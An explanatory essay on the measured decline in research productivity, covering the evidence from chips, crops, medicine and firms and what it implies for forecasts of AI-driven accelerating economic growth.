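# Declining research productivity and whether accelerating economic growth is over

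## What research productivity is and why it bears on future growth

Growth economists define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that it has fallen by a factor of 41 in the United States since the 1930s, and also finds declines in computer chips, crops and medicine. The economy kept growing because the number of researchers rose almost as fast as their productivity fell.

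Over most of history the world economy grew faster and faster, and some forecasters expect growth to speed up again this century, usually because of artificial intelligence. If each researcher now adds much less than one did in 1930, that looks like a reason to doubt their forecasts. How strong a reason it is depends on why research productivity fell, which economists disagree about.

### Growth rates and technology

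A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Dividing 70 by the rate gives roughly the number of years the quantity takes to double. Income that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while at 0.03% a year doubling would take more than 2,300 years.

World output is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explains that world output equals population multiplied by average income, so it can rise because there are more people or because people are richer on average. Income per person is the better guide to living standards because it adjusts for population size.

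Capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, cannot raise income per person forever on its own. Davidson imagines giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. Output would rise, but a second billion would help less, and after ten billion the next billion would make little difference, because laptops need people to use them. The economist Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that capital in general has diminishing returns like these.

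The remaining way to grow is to get more output from the same labour and capital. Economists measure this with total factor productivity (TFP), written as A. If a factory with the same staff and machines produces 3% more this year than last, its TFP has risen by 3%. TFP can't be observed directly, so statisticians take the growth of output, subtract the part that extra labour and capital account for, and call the rest TFP growth. The result includes more than changes in technology. For example, it also rises when workers move from badly run firms to better ones, a weakness that Bloom and colleagues concede. Economists still usually use TFP to represent the level of technology because they lack a better measure.

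### Why one idea can serve everyone

Technology, unlike a laptop, is nonrival, and this difference shapes the whole theory. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) calls a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and nonrival if one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. Even a skill such as the ability to add is rival, because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once. A product design is nonrival because, once it exists, any number of factories can work from it.

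Romer's example is a maker of disk drives. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, which a factory with 100 workers then produces. To double its output of storage, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If the firm also doubles its design hours, and the extra work yields a 30-megabyte drive, it has doubled every input and makes three times as much storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it comes entirely from both factories being able to use the same design.

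Even though a design is nonrival, the law or encryption can let its owner keep others from using it, at least in part. Firms pay for research because they expect to profit from what it produces.

Charles Jones of Stanford, one of Bloom's co-authors, has done much to spread and revise Romer's theory. Jones (2019) wrote *Paul Romer* after Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. It uses the example of oral rehydration therapy, in which a little sugar, salt and a few cheap minerals in the right amount of water will save a child who is dying of diarrhoea. Saving the next child takes more sugar and salt, but nobody has to discover the recipe again.

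Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per worker. Equipping a million workers with computers requires building a million computers, but the spreadsheet program they use only has to be written once. So if more people search for ideas, and find more, everyone can be richer. This is why growth economists care so much about the number of researchers and how much each of them finds.

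### Two records of growth that point different ways

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays the same. An income that grows at 2% a year becomes almost twenty times as large in 150 years, and the yearly gain in dollars keeps rising even though the rate is constant. Growth is accelerating when the percentage rate itself rises. Economists call accelerating growth hyperbolic when the curve they fit to it reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if the first doubling takes 40 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. No real economy will do this, so the curve has to fail at some point, and the open question is how high the growth rate climbs first.

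Growth in world output appears to have accelerated over the long run. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses a data series from Davidson's colleague David Roodman and finds that growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Extrapolating this pattern suggests that growth will reach 30% within decades, and the curve that Roodman fitted to the data goes to infinity in 2047. Davidson calls growth of world output above 30% a year explosive growth. The world economy would then double every two or three years, instead of every twenty to thirty as it does now. An accelerating-growth prior is a forecast that starts from the long historical rise in growth rates and expects it to resume. In statistics, a prior is the estimate one begins with before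 weighing further evidence.

In the United States, by contrast, income per person has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones (2022) in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes a later article by Jones, which points out that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. The post suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to stay at 2%. Growth has recently fallen below that rate. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, puts yearly growth in income per person at about 2.5% from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000.

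Extending the record of world output to 2100 gives explosive growth, while extending the American record of income per person gives slow growth. The two records don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. World output includes population growth and poor countries catching up with rich ones, while the American series follows income per person in a single country that was at or near the technological frontier for most of the period. The American figures are fairly good but cover a short period. The ancient figures for world output are so rough that, as Davidson allows, growth may have been more or less flat from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE.

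Davidson argues against relying too heavily on the recent record because growth has paused before. It seems to have slowed for a thousand years after 1 CE and then picked up, so 120 steady years cannot rule out another rise. That is fair, although the precedent comes from the same shaky ancient data. Jones treats steady 2% growth as a central fact but not as a ceiling. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though more slowly than enthusiasts expect. Extrapolating from old data will not settle whether growth will accelerate, because that requires some account of what sets the growth rate.

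### The idea production function

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity in which the growth rate of technology equals research productivity multiplied by the number of effective researchers, S. They calculate S by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. A laboratory that spends $20 million a year when skilled workers earn $100,000 counts as 200 effective researchers, even if half of the money goes on equipment.

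An identity is true whatever happens, so it cannot explain anything. The explaining falls to the idea production function, an equation for how fast technology grows with a given research effort:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) notes that economists first used this equation for TFP and have since applied it to single technologies, such as computer hardware, crops and medicine. The constant α sets the overall scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much technology growth increases when more research is done at the same time. If two laboratories race to the same discovery, the slower one adds little, and such duplication puts λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers would only double the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast research gets harder as earlier discoveries advance technology.

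Romer's case has β at zero and λ at 1. The last term drops out and leaves

growth of A = α × S

In this equation, research productivity is α, which never changes. A constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. A subsidy that permanently enlarged the research workforce would therefore permanently raise the growth rate.

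The research workforce grew enormously, but economic growth did not speed up. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the prediction fails for the industrialised economies and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In that family of models, β is above zero, so every advance in A lowers research productivity a little, and steady growth needs a research effort that keeps growing. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth still comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers can rise, which ultimately depends on population growth.

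A worked example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Jones finds that the American data roughly fit β = 3 if λ is 1. Suppose TFP grows at 1.5% a year. A then doubles in about 46 years. With A twice as large, the term A^(−β) is one eighth of what it was, because two multiplied by itself three times is eight. To hold growth at 1.5%, research effort must therefore rise eightfold over those 46 years, or about 4.5% a year, and each researcher at the end contributes one eighth as much to the growth rate as a researcher did at the start. The next doubling takes another eightfold rise, which makes 64 times the original effort after 92 years. (American research effort did grow at nearly that pace, 4.3% a year, but this is no independent check, since the estimate of β comes from the same history.)

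If the number of researchers instead stays constant, growth falls from 1.5% to 0.75% after about 22 years and to 0.5% after about 44. Technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. In Romer's case, growth would have stayed at 1.5% throughout.

In the long run, the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of S, divided by β. If research effort grows at 4.5%, with λ at 1 and β at 3, A grows at 1.5%. The figure of 3 deserves some caution, because a history of steady growth is mostly evidence about the ratio of β to λ. If duplication is severe and λ is really one half, β is about 1.5.

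Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady percentage growth. By this measure, raising a wheat yield from 1 tonne to 1.1 is the same achievement as raising it from 5 tonnes to 5.5, although the second adds five times as much grain. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Should-Read*, Equitable Growth's short comment on the paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark at all. It is a good question, but a different benchmark would not eliminate the problem entirely, because equal absolute steps in A also take more and more research when β is above 1, as it is in Jones's estimate for the American economy.

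### The argument from falling research productivity

Set against the accelerating-growth prior, the finding suggests an argument of three steps:

1. Growth per researcher is falling.
2. The fall shows that opportunities for discovery are running out.
3. So the old acceleration of growth cannot resume.

Davidson considers a closely related objection to forecasts of explosive growth, that growth may have stopped accelerating because diminishing returns to research became much steeper in the twentieth century. Davidson disagrees but grants that it is reasonable to be unsure.

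Step 1 is a measurement, step 2 is an interpretation of it, and step 3 adds the claim that research effort will not grow fast enough to make up for harder discovery. In the idea production function, β determines how many more researchers each further advance requires, but not how many researchers the world will have. Even with β at 3, growth would accelerate if the growth rate of S kept rising.

Economists and forecasters have offered four explanations of the finding. Only one, that researchers have already made the easier discoveries, supports the argument, and it is almost identical to step 2. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes the belief that good ideas are running out as the most widely endorsed reason for the slowdown in productivity growth.

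Another explanation is that the decline comes largely from how economists measure growth and research, which would put step 1 in doubt. Asterisk favours a third explanation, that researchers still find ideas but those ideas raise growth less than they used to, perhaps because they have become harder to sell. Accepting this explanation means rejecting step 2.

The remaining explanation is that growth stopped accelerating because population stopped growing with income. Its advocates dispute the third step but not the first two. They hold that an ideas feedback loop drove the earlier acceleration: more ideas yielded more output, which supported more people and so more researchers, who found more ideas. The demographic transition, after which richer societies have fewer children instead of more, broke that loop in the late nineteenth century. If the advocates are right, research may well have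 become harder, but growth could still accelerate once something other than births multiplies the number of researchers.

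## The measurements: chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's assumption that research productivity stays constant. The assumption was worth testing because, by their account, the overwhelming majority of recent papers on economic growth relied on it.

Bloom and colleagues circulated their results in 2017 and published them in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, with some extra cases and little change to the main figures. In the published abstract, they report that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". Their tables show this in nearly every case, with some interesting exceptions.

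### From national totals to single products

Jones had already shown in 1995 that American growth did not rise with the number of researchers. Several economists replied that national totals could be misleading. Jones says in his 2023 lecture slides, *How I Work and Other Random Points*, that this reply was the reason for the later study.

Suppose an economy with 100 products and 1,000 researchers, ten to each product, expands to 1,000 products and 10,000 researchers. Each product still has ten researchers, who improve it at the same percentage rate as before, so the economy grows no faster. Research productivity for each product is unchanged, but in the totals, ten times as many researchers produce the same growth, which looks like a 90 percent fall in productivity. To rule out this possibility, Bloom and colleagues had to compare the number of researchers working on a single product with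 how fast that product improved.

Measuring single products has the opposite weakness. Every product might run into diminishing returns while the economy keeps growing because people invent new ones, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to the internal combustion engine. A study of steam engines would miss this growth, but national totals should include it because they cover new industries. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured both single products and the whole economy.

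They admit that their conclusion could still be wrong in one case, if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones as productively as ever. They think this is unlikely, because it is hard to see why a growing population would never put more people to work on new products.

### Turning spending into researchers

Companies usually report how much they spend on research. Correcting that figure for inflation does not make it comparable over time, because wages can rise faster than prices. Suppose technology doubles and real wages double with it. A laboratory that keeps the same 200 people now has twice the wage bill after inflation. If those people still produce growth at the old rate, dividing growth by inflation-adjusted spending would make their productivity appear to have halved. Dividing the spending by the current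 wage instead gives 200 researchers in both years, so measured productivity correctly stays the same.

The method also partly adjusts for differences in talent. If laboratories hire the best people first, later recruits will earn less, so each will count as less than one researcher.

The wage Bloom and colleagues use, the average income of men with at least four years of college, is a weak point. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, pay for a graduate of constant ability rose faster than this average, and the method counts too many researchers in recent years and exaggerates the fall in research productivity.

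In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of wage matters. They repeated the calculations with a wage that grew one percentage point a year faster, and again with national output per person in place of the wage. For the whole economy, research productivity then falls by 4.1% or 4.4% a year, against about 5% with the original wage. The choice of wage affects the estimate, but far too little to remove the decline.

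### The American economy since the 1930s

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues compare average TFP growth in each decade with national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. TFP growth in the 2000s was a bit more than half what it had been in the 1930s, which accounts for a factor of less than two in the productivity decline. The remaining factor of 23 is the increase in research effort. Research productivity therefore fell mainly because effort multiplied and growth did not rise with it, and only secondarily because growth slowed. At this rate research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States must double its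 research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased. It still fell by a factor of eight from the 1960s to the 2000s.

American companies also use ideas from abroad, so it may make sense to count foreign researchers too. Bloom and colleagues find that the decline is about as large or larger when they are included. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold after 1981. With China and Russia added, the number rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015.

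Research effort has kept growing since, though more slowly in the rich countries. According to Jones, research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8% a year. Growth in world research employment barely slowed, from 3.2% a year between 1991 and 2003 to 3.0% a year afterwards.

In the 2020 version, Bloom and colleagues argue that an error in measured growth could explain the whole result only if it were of a very unusual kind. Research effort in their cases doubles every 10 to 15 years, so for research productivity to be constant, true growth rates would have to double that often too. A growth rate that started at 2% and doubled every 13 years would reach 64% after 65 years. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth every year, research productivity would be higher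 throughout but would still have fallen steeply.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and compare it with the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment.

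Research effort rose by a factor of 18 over the period, while chip density kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, an average of 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, the increase in research effort would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

Deciding which research to count is the hard part, because firms such as IBM and Samsung make many things besides processors. Even Intel broadened its work, and semiconductors fell from 75% of its patents in 1970 to 8% by 2010. Bloom and colleagues estimate how much of each firm's research to count from the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Research productivity falls by a factor of 8 if they apply this to every firm, and by a factor of 26 if they instead count all the research of specialised chip firms and give less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips.

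Research productivity fell by an estimated factor of 347 for Intel alone and 352 for Intel and AMD together. These figures are a poor measure of how hard chips are to improve. Intel was a small young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its later growth partly replaced research that other firms had been doing. The range from 8 to 26 is more informative.

Duplication could explain some of the decline. If λ is three quarters instead of one, effective effort rose by a factor of about 9 instead of 18, and if λ is one half, it rose by a factor of about 4. But as long as extra researchers contribute anything, constant growth from a growing workforce means each unit of effort achieved less. Bloom and colleagues note that economists have no agreed value for λ.

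Knowledge from other fields could also distort the measurement. A discovery in materials science may improve chips without appearing in any chip maker's budget. Such discoveries raise measured research productivity, so they could explain the decline only if they contributed much more in the 1970s than later. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports no evidence that they did. It treats missing early research as a greater concern, because firms disappear and leave poor records, so its data deliberately include once-important firms such as Fairchild.

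The 2020 version adds a second measure, TFP growth in the semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011. Using this measure, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13, depending on which spending they include.

Chips offer the clearest comparison between progress toward a well-defined technical goal and the number of people pursuing it, but the meaning of that comparison is more debatable. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to say that progress became harder when the latest doubling started from chips about 32 million times as dense as those of the early 1970s.

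### Crop yields

Progress in farming is much slower, but its long-run records are among the best. Yields per acre of American corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues studied these crops from 1969 to 2009. They smoothed the yields to remove the effects of weather and pests, then compared growth over the following five years with public and private research spending.

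"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts crop research in two ways. The narrow count covers only work on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad count adds research on crop protection, including herbicides and pesticides.

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
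|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23.0 times | down 52.2 times | up 5.3 times | down 12.0 times |
| Soybeans | up 23.4 times | down 18.7 times | up 7.3 times | down 5.8 times |
| Cotton | up 10.6 times | down 3.8 times | up 1.7 times | up 1.7 times |
| Wheat | up 6.1 times | down 11.7 times | up 2.0 times | down 3.8 times |

Cotton is the exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3% a year on the broad count. It rose because cotton yield growth nearly tripled over the period while research effort less than doubled. Corn yield growth, by contrast, fell by more than half while seed research expanded enormously.

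The exact numbers for any one crop don't deserve much weight. The records do not give annual research spending for each crop, so Bloom and colleagues interpolated between a few benchmark years. They had no direct breakdown by crop of private spending on crop protection, so they averaged three related measures instead. The cotton exception depends partly on that estimate. When only seed research is counted, research productivity fell for cotton too, though less than for the other crops.

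Farmers might also have expanded onto worse land, which would hold down average yields even if seeds were improving quickly. In the 2020 version, Bloom and colleagues reply that the acreage of some crops shrank, and that land quality would have had to worsen at an implausible and ever-faster pace to explain the result. The decline in research productivity also appears in data for individual states.

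Yields are only one measure of progress in farming. The 2020 version also includes TFP for American agriculture as a whole, which takes account of labour, machinery and other inputs. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by 2.4% to 2.7% a year from 1970 to 2007 if they count American research, and by 4.5% to 4.7% a year from 1980 to 2010 if they count research worldwide, depending on which of the two alternative wage series they use. An OECD survey describes other evidence that technological progress in American agriculture has slowed, and that neither climate change nor pests can easily explain the slowdown.

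### New drugs, cancer and heart disease

Medicine is harder to measure because a new treatment has no obvious equivalent of bushels per acre. Bloom and colleagues first count the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. For this measure, they ask only whether researchers can keep the number of approvals constant, which is less demanding than constant percentage growth.

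From 1970 to 2014 the drug industry's research effort rose by a factor of 9. Its research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but then roughly doubled over the next seven years, leaving the total fall at a factor of 5 by 2014. This could be the start of a new trend or just a few good years, and the series stops in 2015, too early to tell which.

Counting drugs gives a minor addition to a crowded market the same weight as a cure. To account for how important each drug is, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also looks at deaths from particular diseases. It measures progress by multiplying the share of deaths that a disease causes, the years of life that a typical victim loses, and the percentage by which mortality from the disease falls. For example, if a disease causes a quarter of deaths and a typical victim loses 12 years, a 4% fall in its mortality saves 0.12 years per person,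 or 120 years of life per 1,000 people.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical output in years of life saved rather than percentage growth in life expectancy, because lifespans don't grow exponentially. American life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. A medical system that keeps adding the same number of years therefore counts as having constant output.

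Data on research spending by disease are hard to obtain, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by the number of scientific articles on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical literature. A narrower count includes only articles that involve clinical trials.

| Disease | Effort, all articles | Fall in research productivity | Effort, clinical trials | Fall in research productivity |
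|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | up 3.5 times | 1.2 times | up 14.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | up 5.9 times | 8.2 times | up 16.3 times | 22.6 times |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | up 5.1 times | 5.3 times | up 24.2 times | 25.3 times |

Research productivity for cancer rose substantially from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then declined. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. For breast cancer the figure fell from about 16 years to less than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. That fits the common experience that a new method opens up a field before people exhaust it, but two overlapping cancer series are weak evidence.

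The medical case studies are the weakest. The number of articles can grow without more research if scientists publish more often or if trials become the normal way to test a treatment. The cancer measure also relies on five-year survival, which can improve just because doctors diagnose the disease earlier. For all cancers together, the count of articles shows almost no decline in research productivity, and at λ = 0.75 it shows a rise of 0.4% a year. The heart disease figures look more reliable because they use the death rate for the whole population aged 55 to 64, and the decline is large by both measures of research.

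### Companies in the United States, Germany and China

Chips, crops and diseases may not be typical of the economy, so Bloom and colleagues also studied American companies listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2015. They reasoned that a firm with better ideas will usually expand, so they divided each firm's growth in sales by its effective number of researchers. They did the same for growth in stock market value, employment and sales per worker.

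Among firms tracked for two decades, research productivity measured by sales fell by a factor of 3.9 on average. It fell by a factor of 9.2 among those tracked for three decades and 40.3 among those tracked for four. Firms varied widely. Research productivity rose at 22% of firms in the two-decade group and 12% in the three-decade group. Almost no firms had near-constant research productivity.

The largest of these numbers comes from only 149 firms, and the way they were selected probably exaggerates it. To stay in the sample, a company had to survive and have growing sales in the decades compared. Many such firms will have started small, grown very fast on a modest research budget, and then slowed as they became large. Their research productivity would fall even if the economy as a whole were no worse at producing new ideas. Using sales per worker gives a much milder result, a 3.5-fold fall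 over four decades. The basic finding still holds under several changes to the sample, and the 2020 version of the paper also finds a decline in Census data on manufacturers.

The OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* describes what Boeing and Hünermund found when they applied the same method to Germany and China. Their German data come from an innovation survey covering 1992 to 2017 that includes many small private companies. Their Chinese data cover firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2001 to 2019. Because a firm had to appear in two consecutive decades, they could use only 1,121 of 64,902 German firms and 516 of 3,947 Chinese ones.

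In Germany, research productivity fell by 5.2% a year, averaged across the measures of growth. This is very close to the figure for the American economy, but the match may be partly luck, because the German figure comes from individual firms and the American one from national totals. In China, research productivity fell by 23.8% a year, halving about every three years.

Research productivity fell about five times as fast at the Chinese firms as at the German firms, and nearly all of the difference came from how fast the firms expanded research. Effective researchers increased by 21.9% a year at the Chinese firms, compared with 3.3% in Germany. The rest of the fall, only about 2% a year in each country, came from declines in the firms' own growth rates. The gap therefore does not show that ideas were running out five times as fast in China.

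China was also catching up. A company behind the technological frontier can grow by adapting methods that foreign companies have already developed, which may take only a little research. As it approaches the frontier, it has less to copy and must discover more for itself, so its research productivity will fall even if discovery at the frontier is no harder than before. A country at the frontier is therefore a better test than China of whether world growth can accelerate again.

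Chinese research productivity fell much more slowly in the last decade of the data. Boeing and Hünermund find a decline of 7.3% a year between 2010–14 and 2015–19, closer to the German and American rates. This is consistent with Chinese firms getting close to the frontier, though it is a single comparison of two five-year periods.

The OECD essay also warns that a firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors. Its sales then rise without a matching gain for the economy, so the method can overestimate how productive the firm's research is. Earlier work suggests that real productivity gains outweigh this effect. The effect also could explain the downward trend only if firms had taken less business from one another over time.

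### How quickly research gets harder

The severity of diminishing returns in a field depends on both how far research productivity fell and how much progress the field made in the meantime. Bloom and colleagues account for both with the parameter β, which they calculate by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology.

For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35 = 0.2. For the economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is above 3. The 2017 version gives 3.4, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports the published estimate as 3.1.

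Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though diminishing returns are much weaker for chips. Each 1% improvement in chip density made further research about 0.2% less productive, while each 1% improvement in the economy's technology made it about 3% less productive. Chip research became so much harder because chips improved so much. At two years per doubling, chip density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. With β at 0.2, each doubling requires only about 15% more research effort than the one before, but over 21 doublings that compounds to a factor of roughly 19.

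The table below gives the published estimate for the economy and the 2017 estimates for everything else. The last column is 2^β, the factor by which research effort must increase to maintain the same growth rate after the technology doubles.

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Effort needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | −5.1% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
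| Corn, seeds only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 147 times |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Soybeans, seeds only | −7.3% | 6.3 | 79 times |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4% | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Cotton, seeds only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | 0.5 times |
| Wheat, seeds only | −6.1% | 6.8 | 111 times |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 | 13 times |
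| Listed firms, sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |

Medicine is missing because its output is measured in numbers of drugs or years of life rather than as a percentage growth rate, so β would depend on the units.

Bloom and colleagues attribute the heavy spending on chip research to demand for better chips. Almost every industry can use better computers, so hiring more researchers stays profitable even as each one achieves less. They overstate when they say that chip research grew faster than research anywhere else, since their own figures show faster growth in seed research for corn and soybeans, though that research achieved much less.

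If the whole economy had the β of chips, the 4.3% yearly rise in American research effort would sustain TFP growth of about 21% a year. With the economy-wide estimate of 3.1, it sustains about 1.4%. Growth might be faster than the national average suggests if more progress came from fields like computing, although cheaper computation is only useful if people can turn it into other goods.

Comparing β across fields requires caution because it depends on what counts as progress. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness would grow half as fast as the count, and β would be 0.4. Bloom and colleagues get 0.3 when they use TFP in the semiconductor industry instead of transistor counts. No plausible measure of progress brings β for chips near the estimate for the economy.

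The estimate of β for the whole economy is uncertain because it depends on the wage series and the value of λ. With the alternative wage series, β drops to 2.5 or 2.6, and keeping up the same growth rate after TFP doubles takes about six times the research effort instead of almost nine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts β at 2.4 if λ is three quarters, but a doubling of TFP still calls for about nine times the effort because extra researchers add less when λ is below 1.

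The method also has a statistical problem. It compares research productivity at two dates with the progress made between them, which *Estimating Idea Production* says is unreliable if growth contains any random variation. The version Bloom and colleagues use happens to work well in their cases, but the survey recommends estimating β directly from the idea production function.

Finally, the calculation attributes the whole fall in research productivity to the advance of technology. If research also became less effective for some other reason, such as heavier regulation or more effort spent on protecting old products, that would raise the estimate of β too. The estimates therefore don't show whether productivity fell because easy discoveries became scarce. They also come from data that end by 2015, before AI systems did any substantial share of research, so they measure only how quickly human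 research became less productive.

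## View one: the easier discoveries have been made

The most popular explanation for the fall in research productivity is that people made the easy discoveries first. Economists call this fishing out, after a pond in which every catch leaves fewer fish for the next person. Good ideas may be running out, or plenty may remain but take longer and longer to reach.

### Inventions that can happen only once

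The economist Robert Gordon of Northwestern University makes the best-known historical case for this view. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, produced electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing. The third began around 1960 with computers.

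Gordon credits the second industrial revolution with fast productivity growth from 1890 to 1972, as people built on it with air conditioning, home appliances, motorways and the like. He credits computers with only a short revival, from 1996 to 2004.

Gordon argues that many of the changes from the second industrial revolution "could happen only once". In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Piped water ended that chore, so later inventions can't repeat the gain. Central heating and air conditioning already keep a house comfortable all year, so a better heater would add little. Travel kept getting faster until the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, but airliners now fly slightly slower than it did, to save fuel.

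Indoor temperature is a better example of a problem that can be fully solved than speed is. People have an ideal temperature, and once a house stays there the problem is solved. Speed has no such endpoint. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so engineers knew how to go faster, but it was too expensive and too noisy.

The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* also recounts a choice that Gordon likes to give audiences. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop and indoor toilets, or keep the iPhone, Facebook and everything else invented since, but give up running water. Audiences laugh because the answer is obvious. The choice conveys the value of plumbing well, but it compares ten years of inventions with one of the most valuable in history, and most earlier decades would lose that comparison too.

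The case against renewed acceleration comes from Gordon's long record of income per person in the leading economy, which was Britain until 1906 and the United States afterwards. Income took about a century to double after 1800, but only 28 years from 1929 and 31 years from 1957. Gordon expects the next doubling, from 2007, to take almost a century again. In what he calls a "provocative fantasy", growth falls to 0.2% a year by 2100, about the rate in Britain before 1700.

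If growth follows a hump like this, forecasters who extrapolate the long acceleration are extending its rising side past the peak. Growth sped up while people were making changes that they could make only once, and it slowed when they had made most of them. That history would give no reason to expect another acceleration, which is why proponents of the depletion view infer from harder discovery that acceleration is over.

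Depletion is only part of the forecast, however. Gordon attributes much of the expected slowdown to six "headwinds": demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and debt. An ageing workforce would slow the growth of income per person even if discovery were as easy as ever. The lack of growth before 1750 shows that growth isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that growth will end.

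Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, reports that output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 1.0% from 2006 to 2016, even though the number of patents was rising. Gordon rejects the claim that everything useful already exists, and argues that digital technology has matured, so further innovation raises productivity less than it did around 2000.

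Tyler Cowen of George Mason University also argued that the economy was stagnating (ITIF 2012). His short book *The Great Stagnation* (2011) popularised the image of low-hanging fruit, but its subtitle ends by saying that America "will (eventually) feel better". Cowen thinks the easy gains have run out for now and that new technology will bring more. On this view, growth could speed up again even though discovery has become harder, so the argument against acceleration depends on Gordon's version.

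### Searching a fixed pool of ideas

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Samuel Kortum built a mathematical model of depletion to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

In the model, doing research is like drawing numbers from a hat whose contents never change. Each number is the efficiency of a possible new technique for making some product. A draw is useful only if it beats the best technique found so far, in which case the researcher patents it and it becomes the new record.

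Suppose researchers have made 99 draws. The hundredth is as likely as any other to be the best of the hundred, so its chance of setting a record is 1 in 100. After 999 draws, the chance is 1 in 1,000. To keep setting records at a steady pace, researchers must make more draws each year. Going from 100 draws to 200 produces about as many new records, on average, as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

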